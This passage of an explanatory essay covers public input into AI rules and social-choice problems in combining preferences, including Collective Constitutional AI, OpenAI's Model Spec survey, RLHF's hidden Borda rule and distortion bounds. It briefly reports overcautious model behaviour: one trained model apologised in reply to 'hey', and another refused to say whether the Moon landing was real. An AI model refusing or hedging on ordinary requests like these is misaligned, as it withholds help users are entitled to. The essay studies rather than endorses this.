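A scores 271/302 × 11/102 ≈ 0.10, and B scores 196/302 × 66/102 ≈ 0.42. A would win a majority vote, but its low support in the smaller group puts its score far below B's.

The lowest-scoring statement included in the public constitution scored 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 percent support in both groups. This is a demanding standard, but it protects only minorities that vote as a bloc on many statements. If disabled people made up 5 percent of each group and all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, support would be 95 percent in both groups, and the statement would pass with a score of about 0.90.

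The participants agreed on most things. For the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could therefore transcend partisan divides. However, few people oppose honesty or clear answers, and statements that divided the groups were left out of the constitution. One said the AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and another said it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The model therefore received no guidance from the public on that question.

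### Turning statements into a trained model

The staff added the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they counted in Anthropic's own constitution. They had no independent reason to think 95 was right, but a similar length made the two constitutions easier to compare and training less likely to fail. They could instead have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight.

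Anthropic's staff merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea would not count for more just because several people had submitted it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company's first account of the experiment, says that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better and that the staff are not sure they chose correctly. They also turned each statement into an instruction for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result had 75 principles, according to a comparison that Anthropic (2023) published.

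Huang and colleagues do not describe a vote on the finished text. The average participant had voted on 34 of the 275 statements, and nobody had to rank one principle above another. For example, the constitution calls for responses that are as helpful and as law-abiding as possible, but it does not settle which principle prevails when a user wants help with something illegal but harmless. The researchers acknowledge that they left such choices to the model.

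Training used a method Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. A model produces two answers to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices supply the reward for further training, much as human preferences do in RLHF. The researchers trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, using the same data, settings and number of training steps.

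They used the same prompts for both models, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake". A principle about disabled users can have little effect if hardly any prompts involve disability. The first versions also put so much weight on avoiding harm that one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses. The staff reduced that weight after people tested the models. Participants had not voted on this weight, although it affected how the model treated every user.

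Anthropic's staff doubted they could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, so a city council or national regulator that wanted to repeat the exercise would probably depend on a company.

### How the public's model differed

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

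The two models were about equally capable. The scores in the last two rows of the table come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply. A score of zero means a model did as well as Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the time.

| Test | Trained on the public constitution | Trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
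| School mathematics problems answered correctly | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

In 2023, Anthropic reported no significant difference in harmlessness, whereas Huang and colleagues call the gap "only just" significant. With a gap of 22 points, people would choose the better-rated model about 53% of the time, so users would hardly notice the difference.

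The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, religion and disability. Each question describes a situation but omits the information needed to answer it, which reveals whether the model relies on a stereotype. When asked whether a grandfather or his grandson struggled with a phone, for example, an unbiased model replies that it cannot tell. Anthropic describes the difference as "clear but small". The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so a second pair might show a larger difference or none.

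On political questions, the public's model matched Americans' opinions slightly less closely than the other model did, across every group from very conservative to very liberal. This is probably because it more often declined to take a side, as participants who wanted impartiality had asked. A model can therefore follow the public's rules without giving answers that match the public's opinions. It was less reticent on questions of fact, and explained why the Moon landing was real when the other model refused to answer.

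These differences are consistent with the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model obeyed its principles. The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the changes were what people wanted, since the researchers did not ask the participants to judge the result.

### Grants from OpenAI and forums at Meta

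OpenAI funded trials of democratic processes for governing AI's behaviour, according to its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an account of a talk by the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project. The company started with a programme called "Democratic Inputs to AI", which offered ten grants of $100,000 in May 2023 and received applications from nearly 1,000 teams. One winning team used a language model to write a short list of statements meant to represent a group's opinions proportionally. Another collected difficult cases for people to judge, much as courts build up precedents.

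The teams reported in January 2024 that opinions often changed, sometimes from day to day, and that people with little internet access were hard to recruit. If opinions change that often, a company that consults the public once and trains a model on the answers may soon be following views that people no longer hold. OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not be binding.

Meta had people discuss issues rather than vote on statements. In 2023 it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which also took part in Taiwan's assembly, brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed in small groups how chatbots should behave, including whether they should remember past conversations and seem human. Majorities accepted both as long as the user knew. Participants had more chance to hear each other's reasons than Anthropic's had, but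 Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at Meta, note in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Meta's Community Forums only inform its policies and products.

### OpenAI compares its Model Spec with public opinion

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which the company directly questioned about 1,000 people in 19 countries about the behaviour of its own models. Roughly a third of them lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

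OpenAI showed each participant between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and gave their reasons, without being asked to read OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared the two rankings.

People and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the result is good but less impressive than it sounds. The ranking model is also a poor substitute for the document, because OpenAI had already trained it on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that the training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

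Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' reasons. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But one person cannot read comments from a million participants, so a larger exercise would probably rely more on the automated method.

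OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting a few. LLMBase's news report *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says that the company updated its guidelines on writing political content, but refused to allow political content tailored to particular recipients because somebody could use it to target individuals on a large scale. The report says that OpenAI also postponed a change on erotica. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) also lists tailored political content and erotica among the changes that OpenAI did not adopt.

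The refusal on political content is defensible. A persuasive letter to one voter looks harmless, but ten million letters, each written to exploit what a campaign knows about its reader, might not. Participants judged one answer at a time, and OpenAI says that its study did not ask them to consider such wider effects. OpenAI could have explained the danger to them and asked them to choose again, which would have shown whether they supported the refusal or whether it overruled an informed preference. It did not check any of its final proposals with them.

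### Does any current model depend on public input?

The public has had some influence on OpenAI's models, because the company trains them towards a specification shaped partly by public feedback, though staff approve every final change. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) attributes some of the specification's changes to pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI also attributes many other changes to public feedback, but it lists feedback forms, public criticism and deliberate efforts to gather "democratic inputs" together, so it is unclear how much came from organised exercises and how much from people who happened to write in.

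The evidence of lasting influence is weaker for Anthropic. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company used one clause of the public constitution to train a model that it released. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had taken a principle on respect for disability rights from the experiment. But in January 2026 it replaced its list of short principles with a long text that explains its reasoning, so its earlier use of one clause does not show that its current Claude models depend on what those 1,002 Americans wanted.

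Researchers have also used the public constitution to judge models' answers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes a way of training models on feedback from a panel chosen by lot. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anybody can download, and existing feedback from people around the world on chatbots' answers. One version was trained only on feedback from a panel that met quotas for the American population, and another was trained on everybody's feedback. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, judged the versions' answers against each of the public constitution's 75 principles. The version trained on the panel's feedback came first under all five methods of combining the rankings.

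This suggests that choosing the raters carefully can bring a model closer to what a population wants without new rules. But the judge was another language model, with its own interpretation of vague principles such as "least scary". The researchers also tested a small research model, not a widely used product.

*Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal from November, would have citizens continually revise a constitution for "sovereign" models, which countries develop for themselves. Continual revision would help with the changing opinions that OpenAI's grant recipients observed. The proposal is explicitly provisional, and it describes a possible process without reporting that any company has adopted it.

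### How much power did the public have?

A company can use public input in a model and still keep all the power to decide. Ovadya and colleagues define "Democracy Levels" from 0 to 5, according to how much of a decision an organisation hands over. The table applies them to OpenAI's rules on political content.

| Level | What the public process does | What this would mean for the rules on political content |
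|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | OpenAI writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | OpenAI asks for people's views and decides how to use them |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | A public panel writes the rules, and OpenAI adopts them unless it amends or vetoes them on grounds set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | OpenAI must adopt the panel's rules if they are lawful and technically feasible |
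| 4 | Starts automatically | A set event, such as plans to release a new model, triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Governs the process itself | Public institutions also decide when and how such panels meet |

OpenAI's 2025 exercise was at level 1. The company chose the prompts, wrote the proposals and reviewed them internally. To reach level 2, it would have had to publish its grounds for a veto in advance and have a panel agree on the wording of a rule. It could still have blocked dangerous proposals on those grounds. For example, it could have refused tailored political content if the grounds had included mass manipulation. But it could no longer have rejected a rule for a reason it thought of afterwards.

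Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI "arguably" at level 1 as well. They say it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements, and level 3 if it had made a binding commitment to adopt the result.

A higher level is not always better. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, is at level 4 because its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but nobody designed it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to have representative members, but they can only advise. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are well informed, whether they deliberate and whether outsiders can check what happened. By those standards, Anthropic would have been unwise to bind itself to the results of its 2023 exercise, in which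 people voted on scattered statements without discussing them.

### The charge of participation without power

In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", in which organisations invite people to take part without giving them real influence and then present the result as fair. They also pointed out that much participation in AI is unrecognised work. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) endorse a similar criticism in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. People help to train AI when they solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots or write online reviews, but they typically get no pay, recognition or say in what developers build.

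The companies' exercises improve on that, because participants at least knew they were helping to set rules for a chatbot. The charge still applies to what happened next. Participants had no right to an answer, could not challenge the staff's decisions and could not stop a release. A company can nevertheless tell regulators and customers that it has consulted the public.

One reply from developers and their partners is that the exercises were experiments. Huang and colleagues call theirs a "small and imperfect part" of what is needed, and warn against using it to claim that a model expresses the will of the American people. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their data, which lets critics test other choices. For example, a critic who thinks a threshold of 0.723 was too high can apply a lower one and see which statements would have passed. Publishing the data makes the companies easier to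 hold to account, but it doesn't give participants more power.

Another reply is that the input was useful. Anthropic argued in a policy memo that asking the public can reveal blind spots in a model's design, and the attention to disability is a plausible example. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project called the experiment a success and said it hoped developers would make such processes part of their main models. Divya Siddarth, one of its founders, told Democracy Technologies that many people in the industry doubt that the public understands AI or can be involved directly. Each exercise that produces thoughtful answers weakens that excuse. But useful input does not answer an objection about power, because a suggestion box can also improve a product without giving customers any control over it.

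OpenAI's reply is the strongest, because it concerns safety. A company can see risks that survey respondents cannot, and it remains responsible if a popular rule causes harm. This justifies a veto, but it does not explain why the company should be free to choose its grounds after seeing the proposals, or why nobody outside should review its decision.

Ovadya and colleagues answer some objections to companies giving up more control. One objection is that governments should regulate companies instead. They reply that regulation is necessary but often slow, and that AI crosses borders. Another is that consultation would slow development. They reply that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones. They also argue that sharing power could harm a company less than losing public trust or having regulation forced on it. This is still a prediction, and a company that expects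 little regulation has less reason to accept it. In late 2026 the United States had no federal law on frontier models to make the threat of regulation credible.

What the public is asked about may matter as much as how much power it has. According to Bachmann and colleagues, the public could have a say at many stages of development, starting with whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing a decision is strongest when the decision has large effects that people cannot avoid. Their examples include how safe a more capable model must be before its release. The exercises at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were about how a chatbot should answer, which mostly affects the person using it. None of them covered how much risk of losing control of a model the public would accept, or whether to release the model.

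## Can many people's preferences be combined into one set of rules for an AI system?

Anthropic used the Polis formula, one of many ways to combine votes, to turn the votes of about 1,000 Americans into a constitution. Another method could have produced different rules from the same votes. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective choice, has shown that every method has drawbacks. Someone has to choose which drawbacks to accept, and AI developers often do so without noticing.

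### Three groups and a risky request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household chemicals give off poisonous gas when mixed. The chatbot could refuse, answer with a warning, or answer fully. Three groups of equal size rank these responses differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Refuse | Warning | Full answer |
| Practical | Warning | Full answer | Refuse |
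| All-or-nothing | Full answer | Refuse | Warning |

The all-or-nothing group puts the warning last because it thinks a warning insults honest users and does not stop dishonest ones.

Two of the three groups prefer a refusal to a warning, two prefer a warning to a full answer, and two prefer a full answer to a refusal. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in the 18th century.

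When preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If a company put two of the three responses to a vote and then matched the winner against the third, the third would always win. Staff who wanted the chatbot to refuse could get that result by holding the first vote between the warning and the full answer.

A cycle would not arise if everyone placed the responses on the same scale from most to least cautious and preferred those closest to their own ideal. One response would then win a majority against each of the others. The all-or-nothing group prevents this because it prefers both ends of the scale to the middle.

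### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a more general result. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and asked whether any rule could meet these conditions:

- *Any rankings*: the rule works however people rank the options.
- *Consistency*: the collective ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles.
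- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- *Independence*: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- *No dictator*: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule for two or more people meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the consistency condition, as the three groups show. Rules that award points for each place in a ranking usually fail the independence condition.

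The theorem means that a developer cannot promise a method that uses only rankings and has all these properties. It does not mean that every collective choice is arbitrary or that all methods are equally bad. A rule that fails a condition may do so only in rare cases, and people may reasonably care more about some conditions than others.

It also leaves open what happens when people report how strongly they prefer something. Suppose each group scores the responses from 0 to 10.

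| Group | Refuse | Warning | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Practical | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| All-or-nothing | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 23 | 15 |

The warning now wins clearly. But adding the scores assumes that a point means the same to everybody. If each point meant ten times as much to the cautious group, refusing would win by 106 to 95. Amartya Sen, another economist, showed in 1970 that scores avoid Arrow's problem only if there is some way to compare them between people.

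If such comparisons are possible, there is a strong argument for adding up the scores. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that society chooses between options with uncertain outcomes as consistently as a rational person would, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Society's preference must then be a weighted sum of individual preferences, though the theorem does not determine the weights.

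### The voting rule hidden in RLHF

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method gives each answer a score and assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The method makes sense for people who share the same tastes and sometimes make mistakes. If their tastes differ, it treats their disagreement as error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by how often, on average, people choose it over the other answers.

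Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With these scores, the formula predicts that people choose A over B only 42 percent of the time, when the actual figure is 60 percent. No three scores can reproduce all three results, and the best fit matches each answer's average win rate instead.

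Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that further training can magnify a small lead. The harder the developer pushes the model towards high scores, the larger the effect. If the model was equally likely to give A or B before this training, and the push has a strength of 10 in the standard formula, B's lead of 0.3 would make the model about 20 times as likely to give B as A.

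The Borda result holds when developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can score each answer separately, but real systems can behave differently. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. This turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat, so A would win. This seemingly routine data cleaning can therefore change which answer the model gives.

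### A fault or a fair compromise?

If A is a full answer, B an answer with a warning and C a refusal, B looks like a fair compromise because it is nobody's last choice, whereas 40 percent of people like A least. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count rewards broad acceptability and penalises answers that divide people. Critics reply that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones, which may matter much more for a request to write a satire than for a question about chemicals.

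It is harder to defend the fact that B won only because C, the refusal, was an option. Without it, A would have won by 60 to 40, even though C was nobody's first choice and people's opinions of A and B were the same either way. Arrow's theorem leads us to expect this failure of independence, which is a particular problem for chatbots because a language model usually generates the options.

Suppose the model writes four versions of the full answer that differ only in wording, and people choose between them at random. Each version then has an average win rate of 0.54 and B's falls to 0.52, so the full answer now wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Developers must then decide how similar two answers have to be to count as neighbours.

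People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who want A pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A would win.

Borda count does not reliably protect minorities either, because with only two options it is the same as majority voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20 percent of students who need it and annoys the others by 1 point, mentioning it has an average benefit of 1.2 points, but the comparisons record only that 80 percent were against it, not how strongly each student felt.

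*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns of diluted majorities, erased minorities and raters who label strategically. More broadly, it argues that every way of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions. B may well be the better answer for the 60–40 population, but a developer should be able to explain why it chose a rule that favours B, which it cannot do if it thought it was only removing noise from the data.

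Combining conflicting judgements can also make a model less safe. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers.

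The researchers also trained models that give each answer a range of scores, with a wider range when people disagree about the answer. Penalising answers with wide ranges cut one model's preference for harmful answers from 32 to 13 percent without reducing its accuracy in judging helpfulness. The same penalty could make a chatbot avoid any subject on which people disagree, even when they would prefer a plain answer.

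### When training overrules everyone

Practical reward models score features that many answers share instead of scoring each answer separately. This lets them judge answers that nobody has compared, but it creates a further problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that common ways of fitting such models can violate unanimity, meaning that the model can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.

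Their proof uses three answers with two features, which could be detail and caution. The answers have 2, 1 and 0 units of detail, and 1, 1 and 0 units of caution. The larger group values both features equally, while the smaller group dislikes detail and is indifferent to caution, so the two groups rank the answers in opposite orders. The scores that best fit both groups' choices are evenly spaced. Detail alone can produce such scores, so the reward model gives caution no weight.

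Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer, which hardly changes the fit. Suppose the copy of the third answer has slightly less detail and gains twice as much caution as it loses detail. The larger group prefers the copy because the gain in caution outweighs the loss of detail, and the smaller group prefers it because it has less detail. The reward model's scores still depend almost entirely on detail, so it ranks the copy below the original.

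The proof assumes that both people's preferences and the model's scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Under the same assumption, the usual methods can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking when a consistent one exists. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both conditions, but it works by comparing rankings, which is hard to fit into the way developers train models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a more practical algorithm that still violates the conditions, but less often than the standard method.

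Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that more flexible reward models can still violate unanimity, whether they use more complicated formulas or simple neural networks of any fixed width. They restored unanimity for weighted sums by using training comparisons that covered every combination of features evenly and whose answers always differed by the same amount. Real data would not meet those conditions exactly, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations by choosing comparisons more carefully.

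These proofs show that violations can happen, but not that they are common in commercial models. Hollender and Kraiczy's example for curved formulas needs 8 answers at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10, so it has to be more elaborate for a more flexible model. Large groups are also seldom unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. In that setting, an answer could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive the higher score.

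### How much welfare can be lost?

A method can meet Arrow's conditions or fail them without anyone learning how well off it leaves people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead measured the worst loss of average welfare that a method can cause. They call this measure distortion:

distortion = best achievable average welfare / average welfare the method achieves

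If the best possible model would give people an average satisfaction of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained model gives them 0.4, the distortion is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. A method's overall distortion is its highest distortion across all possible populations.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person chooses between answers according to the formula used in RLHF, but with their own scores for the answers. The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more. At β = 5, someone would choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3 percent of the time. The table shows how distortion grows when β is large.

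| Method | If the model may give any answer | If it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β | Exponential in β, or unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Lower limit for any method, with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The last column matters because developers normally keep a model close to its original version during this training. Nash learning, the alternative in the table, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, without giving answers a score.

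For β = 5, the exact lower limit is 2.53, so even the best method can leave people with only about 40 percent of the welfare they could have had. The worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable, because raters' mistakes help show how strong their preferences are. Someone who slightly prefers A will sometimes choose B, but someone who strongly prefers A rarely will. If nobody ever made mistakes, people with weak and strong preferences for A would make the same choices.

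Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it can still do worse than RLHF for some populations. In the 60–40 example it always gives A, because A beats both of the other answers. If A gives the majority a satisfaction of 1 and the minority 0, while B gives the majority 0.9 and the minority 1, average satisfaction is 0.6 with A and 0.94 with B, which RLHF favours. But if B gave the majority only 0.1, its average would fall to 0.46 and A would be better. Each person's ranking is the same in both cases, so rankings alone cannot determine which answer is better.

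When preferences form a cycle, Nash learning chooses among the answers at random. For the three equal groups, the chatbot would refuse, warn or answer fully, each with a one-in-three chance. This divides influence fairly, but it works badly for dangerous requests because a user can ask again, and five attempts would give an 87 percent chance of at least one full answer.

Better questions could recover some of the lost information. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to work out how preferences vary across a population, as long as those preferences have a fairly simple structure. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. To use this information, a developer has to keep each person's answers together instead of pooling them anonymously.

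### Several models in place of one

If one model cannot suit everyone, a company could treat groups of users differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a way to train one system that adjusts its answers to the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, the worst-case guarantee of Nash learning then applies within every group as well as to the whole population.

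A user can belong to more than one group, such as nurses and parents. Training a separate model for every combination of 20 groups could take more than a million models, most of them with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues' method needs only slightly more data as the number of groups grows. However, reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population still takes about ten times as many participants as for one that makes up 10 percent.

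In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the method's distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93 percent of the satisfaction that the best single policy for it would have provided, up from 78 percent with Nash learning.

Giving each group the answer it prefers works for coffee because one person's espresso does not harm anyone else. It would not settle the groups' disagreement about poisonous gas, because a full answer could harm people in all three. Separate answers suit matters of taste, such as tone or length, much better than decisions about risks to others.

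The system also needs information about which groups a user belongs to, and somebody has to name those groups in advance. People may not want a chatbot to record their religion or income, even to improve its answers to them. Halpern and colleagues add that personalising answers can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

### Juries of simulated voters

Another design keeps one system but holds a vote on each answer. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), software learns a few basic patterns of preference from many people's comparisons and describes each person as a mixture of them. Simulated versions of some of these people form a jury. For each request, a language model writes several answers, every juror ranks them, and a voting rule chooses the winner.

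The voting rule is visible, so outsiders can examine it and a developer can replace it. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the least popular answer in each round, because adding near-copies of an answer does not change the result. She compares it with three other rules, including Borda count. In the 60–40 example, Borda count would choose B, while instant-runoff voting and the other two rules would choose A.

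Developers can also update a jury without retraining the language model. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's mixture. In her demonstration, invented jurors represented the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and gave different weights to values such as care, equality and authority. The choice of jurors and the voting rule both substantially affected the results.

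The demonstration used invented jurors, so it does not test whether a simulated jury would vote as real people do. Someone whose opinions do not fit the basic patterns would be represented by an inaccurate juror and would probably never find out. The system also has to write and judge several answers for every one it gives. A simulated jury is best seen as a way to apply known preferences, because its members cannot hear new arguments or change their minds as members of a citizens' panel can.

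### Rules that protect minorities

A developer can also limit how much any person or group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues represent a model as a list of numbers describing how its choices affect the features people care about. If each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those features, a computer can find the model with the highest total welfare within those limits.

| Policy | Effect on each majority member | Effect on each minority member | Average |
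|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | −10 | 1.7 |
| Y | +2 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Z | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |

With no limit on individual losses, X wins. If nobody may lose more than 5 points, Y wins, and if nobody may lose anything, only Z is left. The strictest protection therefore lowers average welfare by 0.7 points. The calculation shows the size of this reduction, but whether the protection justifies it is a moral question.

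Protection of this kind requires information about how strongly people feel, which ordinary comparisons do not provide. It also rewards exaggeration, since a group that overstates its losses can block policies it dislikes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that people have no incentive to lie if the model follows the preferences of one participant chosen at random. In the 60–40 example, A would have a 60 percent chance of winning and B a 40 percent chance. But the lottery is as likely to pick a participant with extreme views as any other, and it ignores compromises that nearly everyone would accept.

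A limit on harm also depends on the baseline against which harm is measured. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare people's welfare with what they would get if the model chose between two options at random. A group could do better than it would under random choice and still be worse off than with the model it uses today.

### What no formula decides

Someone has to decide who the voters are before using any of these methods. The voters could be the people paid to compare answers, the company's customers, the citizens of one country or everyone the model affects. In the college admissions example, a survey of all students would give different results from a survey of paying customers, even with the same voting rule.

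In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) define legitimate stakeholders broadly, as the groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or accountability a system's decision materially affects. For a question about poisonous gas, these could include users, their neighbours, poison specialists and the company. The definition leaves open whether a neighbour's vote should count as much as a specialist's. Bachmann and colleagues think the right weights may differ between stages of development and that people should set them democratically, for instance through a council with expert advisers, though somebody would still have to decide who sits on it.

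Choosing the options can matter as much as choosing the voters, because a vote among existing answers cannot select a response that no model has written. The three groups could only choose whether the chatbot should refuse, warn or answer fully. If it could also ask why the user wanted to know, all three might prefer that, and the cycle would no longer matter. Bao and colleagues recommend that models ask for missing information in such cases, but current models seldom do. In a small test with 91 invented prompts and four models, only 14 percent of responses handled the conflict or uncertainty as the researchers wanted.

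Developers also exclude some preferences before they count any. Bao and colleagues criticise the practice of removing examples on which raters disagree, because it trains models to imitate a consensus that does not exist. Some exclusions are easier to justify, and Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up everyone's preferences, argued in 1977 that the sum should leave out antisocial ones such as sadism and envy. Few people would object to ignoring a user who wants the chatbot to humiliate strangers. People would disagree much more about ignoring a religious majority that wants the chatbot to refuse questions about contraception, and no voting rule determines whether that preference should be counted.

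## Can people with different values agree on how AI should behave?

People from many countries want a chatbot to be accurate and helpful, but they differ widely on whether it needs to share their values. Even people who share a principle tend to disagree about how to apply it to a difficult request. Voting does not end such disagreements, so philosophers and AI researchers have looked for terms that people with opposing moral views could all accept. Their proposals range from principles that everyone endorses for different reasons to having AI simply obey the law.

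### One question from Sydney and Auckland

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how to smack his five-year-old son without injuring him. If he lives in Sydney, the law allows him to use reasonable force to discipline his child. Smacking is a crime in Auckland because New Zealand's parliament abolished parents' legal defence in 2007, though the police need not prosecute trivial cases. In a non-binding referendum two years later, 87 percent voted that a smack "as part of good parental correction" should not be a criminal offence, but the government kept the law. People in both countries still disagree about whether smacking is wrong.

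They could nevertheless agree about the chatbot in four ways, each of which needs different evidence.

| Agreement on | In the father's case | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Values | A child's welfare matters most | People still put it first when it conflicts with something else they care about, such as parents' freedom |
| Rules of behaviour | The chatbot suggests other kinds of discipline and does not explain how to smack | People who disagree about smacking accept the same answers to a range of real requests |
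| Limits never to be crossed | The chatbot never helps anyone to injure a child | Hardly anyone in any large group wants an exception, even after seeing a tempting one |
| A procedure | A parliament, court or citizens' panel decides | People who lose still accept the decision |

One kind of agreement can exist without the others. Two parents who both put their child's welfare first may disagree about whether smacking is good for the child, while a Christian and an atheist may want the same rule for unrelated reasons. Most polls measure only support for a value, not what people would give up for it. Agreement on a procedure is the hardest to establish in advance, since nearly everyone will accept a procedure if they expect to win under it.

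### What people in different countries want

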